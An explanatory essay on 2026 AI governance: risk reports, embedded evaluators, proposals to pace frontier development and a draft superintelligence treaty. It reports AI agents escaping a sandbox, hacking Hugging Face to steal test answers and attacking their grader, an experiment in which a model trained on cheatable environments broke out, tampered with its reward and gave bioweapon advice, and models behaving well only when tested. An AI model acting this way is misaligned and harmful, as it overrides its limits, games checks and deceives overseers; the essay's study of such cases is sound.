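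Anthropic used to favour laws that required little more than disclosure. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. The company had seen this with its own voluntary policies, where requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the effort. By mid-2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. The first three of his five principles for legislation, published that November, cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. (The other two would limit the speed of development.)

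A risk assessment is a developer's written account of what a model could do and why its safeguards are sufficient. Common Dreams reports that Amodei wants companies to produce one before they train an advanced model or use it internally, not only before they sell it. This would close a gap, because a model that helps with a company's research can cause trouble long before any customer sees it. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's framework would require a risk report at least every six months and punish false statements with civil penalties.

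Penalties of that kind can deter lies but can't make a company candid. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could design a reporting requirement that Meta or Musk's xAI would find hard to game if they wanted to. He adds that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept another that it actually follows.

Testing by outsiders is harder to game, unless the company chooses a lenient tester. To prevent this, Anthropic's framework includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have gone further. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have required Department of Energy testing before the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to hand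 over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request.

A mandatory test can still have very little force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would let models through before finishing their evaluations. The Institute also suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

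Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This worry is more serious for some dangers than others. An expert can ask a model for help with a pathogen and judge the answer. Testing whether a model would turn against its developer is much harder, because the model may behave well when it recognises a test.

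Incident reports help with failures that the tests missed. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a serious incident. A later draft bill from the company, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would give outside evaluators 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce about certain imminent dangers. Other developers can learn from such reports, but only if someone notices the incident and survives to report it.

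Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, needs no new regulator. Amodei wants existing negligence law to stay in force, so that a company can still be sued even if it obeys every AI statute. California has already sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents of "loss of control", including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

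The threat of damages gives a company a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. But no company can pay more than it owns, so even a very large developer has too little reason to worry about a catastrophe that would cost many times its value. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability is necessary but not enough on its own.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside assessors can miss a great deal if they see only a finished model and the company's report on it. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside the company, with nearly the same access as employees. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks.

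Six METR employees began working at Anthropic on these terms in October 2026. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic's other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological part of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

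OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for one of them, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms for the other three.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. |
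| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement. |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
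| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo's team will stay for four months and Transluce's for six weeks, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get Transluce's findings unredacted.

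Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must bring in OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

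Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to show the public what it found. This happened with the November report on the pace of Anthropic's research, though work on it had begun well before the embedded arrangement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its broad conclusions freely despite the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable but also convenient for Anthropic, and an outsider who hasn't seen the details can't tell which consideration decided any particular redaction.

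The public therefore has to trust the evaluators, who depend on the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it needs companies to give it access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that it needed good working relationships, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither well supported nor very relevant. Anthropic pays another evaluator, a division of the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better.

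Bank examiners have more power than METR does. A bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit, and the examiners work for an authority that can give the bank orders. METR can warn publicly that a training run looks dangerous, but it can't stop the run. Its warnings would be much more useful to a regulator with the power to do so.

There is also a shortage of people. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

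### Principles between countries

National rules apply only within a country's borders, so some governments want to agree on common ones. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

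A compact of this kind would not itself bind companies. Each government would still have to turn the principles into law, and Burnham has indicated that a dedicated British AI bill should wait until the principles exist. Amir would still see a use for the compact, because he argues that countries outside the race can draft standards that the United States and China would be reluctant to propose to each other but could both accept without appearing to give way. This seems most plausible for rules that already serve both sides. A rule that required either country to give up an advantage would need a way to check that the other had done the same.

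### Approval without a ban

A regulator who has announced that development will continue whatever happens seems to have little bargaining power. A company that knows its model will eventually be released can treat every safety requirement as just paperwork and delay.

Defenders of governing AI reply that in aviation and medicine, regulators can reject a particular product without banning the whole technology. An aviation authority, for example, can refuse to let a particular aircraft fly. Amodei takes this approach in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release if outside testing finds an unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that makes the other three worse. So even if AI will be built, governments don't have to accept any particular model or the release date its developer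 prefers.

The reply is good, but it works only if the regulator can refuse. In aviation and medicine, the manufacturer has to show that its product is safe before selling it. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system. Anthropic's draft bill reverses this burden. As Baker Botts describes it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so automated research is no longer on the list. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

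The draft would also override some state laws, whereas Amodei asks in his November essay for federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI agrees with many of the essay's proposals. But he wrote in a social media post, reproduced by Common Dreams, that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, and that the bill included none of these proposals.

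Approval also requires a test that regulators can trust. Engineers understand well why wings break, so an aviation authority can set a standard and check an aircraft against it. If Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can do this for the most dangerous properties of AI, a regulator who required proof of safety would have to refuse every model above some level of capability until the science improved. For companies, such a licensing system would amount to a halt. A regulator who instead required proof of danger would have to approve the same models.

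Amodei writes that the most powerful AI systems may soon look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need more aggressive rules than he has proposed so far. He thinks it would be a mistake to write those rules before the danger is clearer, just as it would have been a mistake in 2024 to write the rules he proposes now. But he also estimates that Congress can take several years to act, and he forecasts that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time.

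## The argument for slowing down together

If AI improves faster than legislatures can write rules for it, one answer is to slow its development. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so supporters of pacing want the leading developers to slow down at the same time. In the summer of 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI began to ask for this.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter

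On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had hacked other companies. Nolan (2026) describes the incident in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The models used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's production systems and steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) names a second victim, Modal Labs.

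Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but the agents' behavior alarmed Amodei. They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast depends on how fast hacking skills improve, but the faults are documented, and Anthropic's own models have had milder incidents.

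On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan counted more than 1,200 signatories by the next day. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety.

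The statement asked for the ability to slow AI development, without calling for a slowdown yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted this option for later and did not want a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on the statement that companies should start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. In a passage that appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

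### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he argued that the time to slow down had come, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because every company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets embedded evaluators in, so that outsiders can confirm whatever it promises about its pace.
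2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* lists several forms the third could take: a ban on plainly dangerous uses of AI, common tests before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a broad slowdown or temporary halt. Amodei thinks the last is unlikely any time soon, because it would be hard to verify and a country could gain a lot by cheating.

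According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both posted that they agreed. Altman had already moved some way towards this view after the break-in, when he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. Musk's agreement was more surprising, because in June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had given a slowdown "zero chance" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, and had named Musk as someone who would never go along with it. But Musk's post doesn't refute Giansiracusa, since it doesn't commit him to slowing down, and SpaceXAI has more catching up to do than Anthropic.

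### Ways to slow development

The quickest way to slow AI is to limit what companies do with their compute. In the week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worked through the options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a government order requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for customers. They would keep earning money but could not train anything new. The group considers this a stopgap that the US government could impose with almost no preparation.

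A rule meant to last longer might require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. This would be hard to enforce because much research serves both safety and capabilities, and the company always knows more about an experiment than the inspector does. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share for capabilities research would then be paying for results that its competitors could use. But strict publication rules could also make the safety work worse, because a company would be reluctant to use its real production code in experiments it had to publish.

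Another approach is to restrict AI's role in AI research, for example by letting companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This should appeal to sceptics because the rule would barely slow research if AI contributes little to it, but would slow it a great deal if AI contributes so much that progress is about to run away. The public would probably also get access to new models before companies used them to build the next ones, reversing the usual order.

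Amodei's fourth principle for legislation, from his November essay, is a milder version of the same idea. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing this to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from accelerating. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without anyone taking part or understanding the work. OpenAI has also said nobody should attempt this until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

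His fifth principle is to pace the frontier directly. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he considered two kinds of law. One would cap the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. Under the other, which he prefers, a regulator would set capability levels, and companies could not train or deploy models above them until safety and security had improved to match.

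A few hours later, OpenAI published a similar proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They write that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. They also want to limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, since even a perfectly aligned one might be beyond human control. The limit could rise as safety methods improve. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing.

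UA.News points out two gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their scores are hard to compare. And OpenAI doesn't explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules, whereas Amodei wants a regulator with the power to stop it.

Thresholds have an advantage over fixed shares of compute, which gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and the models themselves can help with safety research. Ideally, it would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe and limit that risk to, say, 1% a month. The group admits that this is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

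It also seems hard to enforce. An assessor would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk of a kind of disaster that has never happened, while the company argued for the lower number. The METR risk report that the group mentions as a precedent contains no numerical estimates. Compute shares are a cruder measure, but an auditor can count chips, and a government can't easily manipulate the count to punish a company it dislikes.

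### What the companies have already slowed

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading companies, have each held back some of their work without any agreement. OpenAI described its summer measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and confirmed a further pause in its November statement. Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Amodei announced the latest steps on 30 November.

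| When, in 2026 | Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the environments it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| After the July incidents | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| After the July incidents | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
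| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not stated |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve future models | The first 14 days after training |

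Most of these pauses were for repairs. OpenAI stopped running models that could execute code until it had isolated them better, and it built a monitoring system that uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. It also had reason to think that Astra, a model it was about to finish, might be dangerously good at hacking. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

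Anthropic was slower to admit a need to pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company argued in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training. It had already moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in the spring, before the incidents.

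The November postponement was for more than repairs. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard before training a stronger model. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei accepts that they will make up for part of the delay. But in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together.

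Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic's delay of a training run shows leadership on safety, as the company claimed in November. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the run, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to begin. In October, the company had described a delay of "more than a month" to prospective shareholders as a risk to its business. It also released new models in September and November as usual.

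The filing makes the delay more believable, as Tech Trenches concedes, because a company can get into serious legal trouble for misleading investors. METR's staff at Anthropic could presumably also see whether a large run had started. The cost of the delay is harder to judge. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

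These pauses show that a company can slow some of its work without waiting for its rivals, but they were all fairly short. Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead of a few months, but no company has yet chosen to hold back long enough to lose its lead to a competitor.

### What more time could buy

Slowing down is useful only if people can do something with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and Amodei compares slowing down to study their dangers to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". His claim that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk depends on today's models being much more useful to study.

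Anthropic's August paper contains an experiment of the kind he has in mind. Its researchers suspected that models become reckless partly because some training tasks let them cheat, so they trained a model on 80 real training environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This suggests a cause for some of the summer's incidents and something to fix. The experiment could not have been run on a 2023 model, because models then weren't capable of breaking out of a sandbox.

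Anthropic's April freeze is more direct evidence that slowing down helps. By spring, the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. When it stopped changing them for a month, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and removed those until they were fixed. Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. It didn't prevent the July incidents, though, and reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms.

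But a month spent clearing a backlog is the easy case, because the engineers knew what to look for. Nobody knows whether a year would be enough to learn how to control a superintelligence. Researchers could spend the year well and still not find the ideas they need.

Amodei may also be too quick to dismiss the earlier pause. Besides supporting alignment research, extra time in 2023 could have let governments set up testing agencies, train inspectors and work out how to check a training run in another country, none of which required a dangerous model to experiment on. The 2026 letter calls for these tools because they still don't exist. The AI Futures Project similarly argues for piloting a moderate slowdown now, so that officials have some practice before they need a severe one. Its members disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown should also begin now or wait until AI can fully automate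 coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

### What delay would cost

The most obvious drawback of slowing down is that it could delay cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he mentions this to explain why he doesn't take delay lightly.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to save as many lives as it loses. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%. If advanced AI prevented all those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million more deaths. Lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A one-year delay therefore breaks even if it lowers that chance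 by 0.75 percentage points, and a two-year delay breaks even if it lowers it by 1.5.

Whether a slowdown passes this test depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with. The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed and about 40% under well-run American rules. A takeover might not kill everyone, but if the delay reduced the risk of death by even a tenth of that difference, it would be worth several years of lost cures. But someone who puts the total risk at 1% can't justify a two-year delay this way, because even eliminating the risk would lower it by only one percentage point.

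The calculation leaves out future generations, who could never exist if humanity died out, and the benefits of AI other than longer lives. It also overstates the harm to patients from a slowdown, because cures need trials and factories, and existing models could continue to help scientists in the meantime. But an average doesn't show how unevenly that harm would fall. A person with late-stage cancer can't wait two years for better medicine the way a healthy twenty-year-old easily can.

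Delay could also make later progress more abrupt. Companies would keep buying chips, and under most of the proposals they would use them to serve customers. If the rules then lapsed, a company could switch all those chips to training at once and make years of progress in months. The AI Futures Project compares such unused capacity to dry tinder. Companies might also use a pause to generate training data for later, and engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

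This danger is greatest for a long international agreement that collapses suddenly. The group has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for that case, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It worries less about a slowdown in the United States alone, which couldn't last long anyway. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. China's models are only four to eight months behind, but its developers would slow down too, because much of their progress comes from copying American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

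A threshold that rises in stages would also carry less risk of a sudden jump than a ban that ends on a fixed date. If the rules lasted long enough, the regulator could let companies use the accumulated chips a little at a time, checking each new model before allowing the next.

### Is it enough?

Some critics think the slowdown is far too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was offering to slow to 50. After reading the November essay, he raised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

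Häggström calculates how much delay Anthropic's 14-day wait would add. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. The six waits would then total 84 days. He suspects that six generations is too many, and he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model, so the true delay would be even shorter.

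On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would add up to between 360 and 540 days. That is close to the lower end of the "year or two" he hopes for, and it is the most delay a waiting period of that length could produce. The wait could do more good if testers found a serious fault during it and the agency then extended it. The voluntary version has no agency that could do this. Amodei fairly calls it a small first step and an experiment, but it gives the public very little protection because Anthropic can end it whenever it likes.

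Häggström's deeper complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors must do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, without conditions, and that it could simply stop. Anthropic replied in June by offering to support a halt only if the other leading companies joined. According to Quartz (2026), it argued that if one company paused alone, someone else would take the lead, and the world would be no closer to deciding what to do.

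That is a good reason to prefer a joint slowdown, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to limit itself to 14 days. With a lead of some months, it could wait 30 or 60 days without being overtaken by a rival. OpenAI has a similar concern about its rivals, and complains in its statement that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Each company may therefore be holding back less than it would if it could see what the others were doing. Evaluators could reduce this problem without any new law.

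### Protection for those already ahead

Other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules would protect them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Scientific American noted that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in June, days after confidentially filing to sell shares. UA.News reported that in October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it.

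UA.News also gives a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok. He thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI is taking place in the open, before a public already wary of the industry. This makes a secret bargain less likely, though it doesn't mean the rules will be neutral.

How the rules affect competition depends on which ones Congress chooses. A capability threshold restricts whoever reaches it first, so it would hold back Anthropic and OpenAI while smaller companies caught up. Audits and risk reports favor large companies, which can afford them more easily. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in fifth place would reasonably suspect that a slowdown preserving everybody's advantage would keep it in fifth place. That suspicion is a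 reason to design the rules carefully, but it has no bearing on whether AI agents broke into Hugging Face, or on whether stronger ones might do worse.

### When rivals agree to do less

The step that companies could take soonest could also conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more for less. An agreement by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to train new models more slowly might look very much like an agreement to limit production, whatever their motives. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination need government support, and Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports that he wants the US government to grant waivers so that companies can set safety standards together without breaking antitrust law. In its August paper, Anthropic likewise asks for a mechanism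 that is "lawful" as well as verifiable.

Even without a waiver, the law lets a company publish its own safety policy and decide alone to delay a model, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done, and its rivals can decide to match it. The AI Futures Project suggests that if everyone trusted the same outside risk assessments, companies might gradually slow down in response to one another, but it warns that one defector could start them all racing again. A firm promise to slow down only if a named competitor does so is closer to an agreement, and lawyers would probably advise against it.

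An antitrust waiver would let companies make firmer commitments, but it would put customers at some risk. Companies that meet to discuss how fast to train models could easily go on to discuss prices or how to keep newcomers out. Congress could limit the exemption to safety and require officials to attend the meetings. It could instead pass Amodei's waiting period as an ordinary law, which companies would have to obey without needing to agree with one another. Either bill would then go to a president who has already rejected slowing down.

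## The argument for a treaty that stops the race to superintelligence

Slowing AI development helps only if somebody learns to control AI in the extra time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, doubt that a year or two would be enough. They want governments to agree to stop before anyone builds superintelligence, and to wait until the problem is solved, however long that takes.

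### A race that nobody wins

Yudkowsky and Soares think it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, because nobody yet knows how to make it do what its builders intend. On the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI developers unfavorably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. Physicists understood how the reactor worked, and its operators had safety manuals, which they neglected. Nobody understands a modern AI model well enough to write such a manual for it.

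In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), Häggström explains why a superintelligent machine might kill people without hating them. He defines intelligence as the ability to predict and plan in order to reach a goal, and argues that a machine with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. It could therefore know a great deal about human values without sharing them. He compares the position of people under such a machine to that of pigs and chickens on factory farms.

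If this is right, a government gains nothing by building superintelligence first. Stopping alone would also do little good, since a superintelligence built abroad would kill its citizens too. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty.

Their colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify it. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

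Many more people can accept the argument at the lower figure of 10%, but that figure weakens the claim that nobody can win. A leader who sees a 90% chance of surviving, and enormous power if he succeeds, might take the gamble, especially if he expects a rival to take it anyway. The case for stopping then depends much more on each side being confident that the other has stopped too.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that Yudkowsky and Soares argue far less fully for a treaty than for the danger of superintelligence. A reader who accepts that superintelligence would be catastrophic still needs reasons to think that a treaty is the best way to prevent it and that governments must enact one now. Scher and colleagues offer some reasons to act soon. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous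 model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which is more intrusive. Each year of delay also leaves governments with more chips to find.

Häggström also replies to people who think it is too late. In a podcast conversation, the Swedish editor Adam Cwejman listed political and commercial obstacles to restraint and concluded that "the die is cast". Häggström agreed that the obstacles exist but objected that nobody had yet tried to remove them. Superintelligence doesn't exist, so people can still choose not to create it.

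### Stopping superintelligence without banning AI

The best-known demand for a halt is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the first signatories, along with Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed. The AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group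 Ekō.

Such a broad group can agree partly because the statement is short and doesn't specify what a prohibition would cover or who would enforce it. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary from the time of the launch, interprets it narrowly as a ban on doing anything that has a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. On that reading, a reasonable law would barely affect the rest of AI development. In its launch announcement, the Future of Life Institute also said that AI tools could help people flourish.

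In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, proposes which AI systems to prohibit. He sorts systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable but does only one thing. A small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous. Aguirre would prohibit systems that combine all three properties at or above the human level, and he calls the rest "Tool AI". If a tool acts by itself, he wants its developer to state the probability of failure and justify that estimate, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines. He hopes some properties, such as whether a person can always switch the system off, can be proved mathematically.

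Aguirre's line has become harder to draw since he proposed it in 2025. Models that work alone for hours on software and research already combine his three properties to a considerable degree, so a strict reading of his rule might cover products people use at work.

If nobody knows how far today's models are from superintelligence, a ban that begins just short of it could easily begin too late. A cautious treaty therefore has to forbid a lot of AI development that would never have produced superintelligence. MIRI's draft does this, which makes it much stricter than many signatories of the statement may have had in mind.

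### What one draft treaty would require

The draft would set up a council, initially made up of the United States and China, that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would employ the specialists and propose changes to the rules. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

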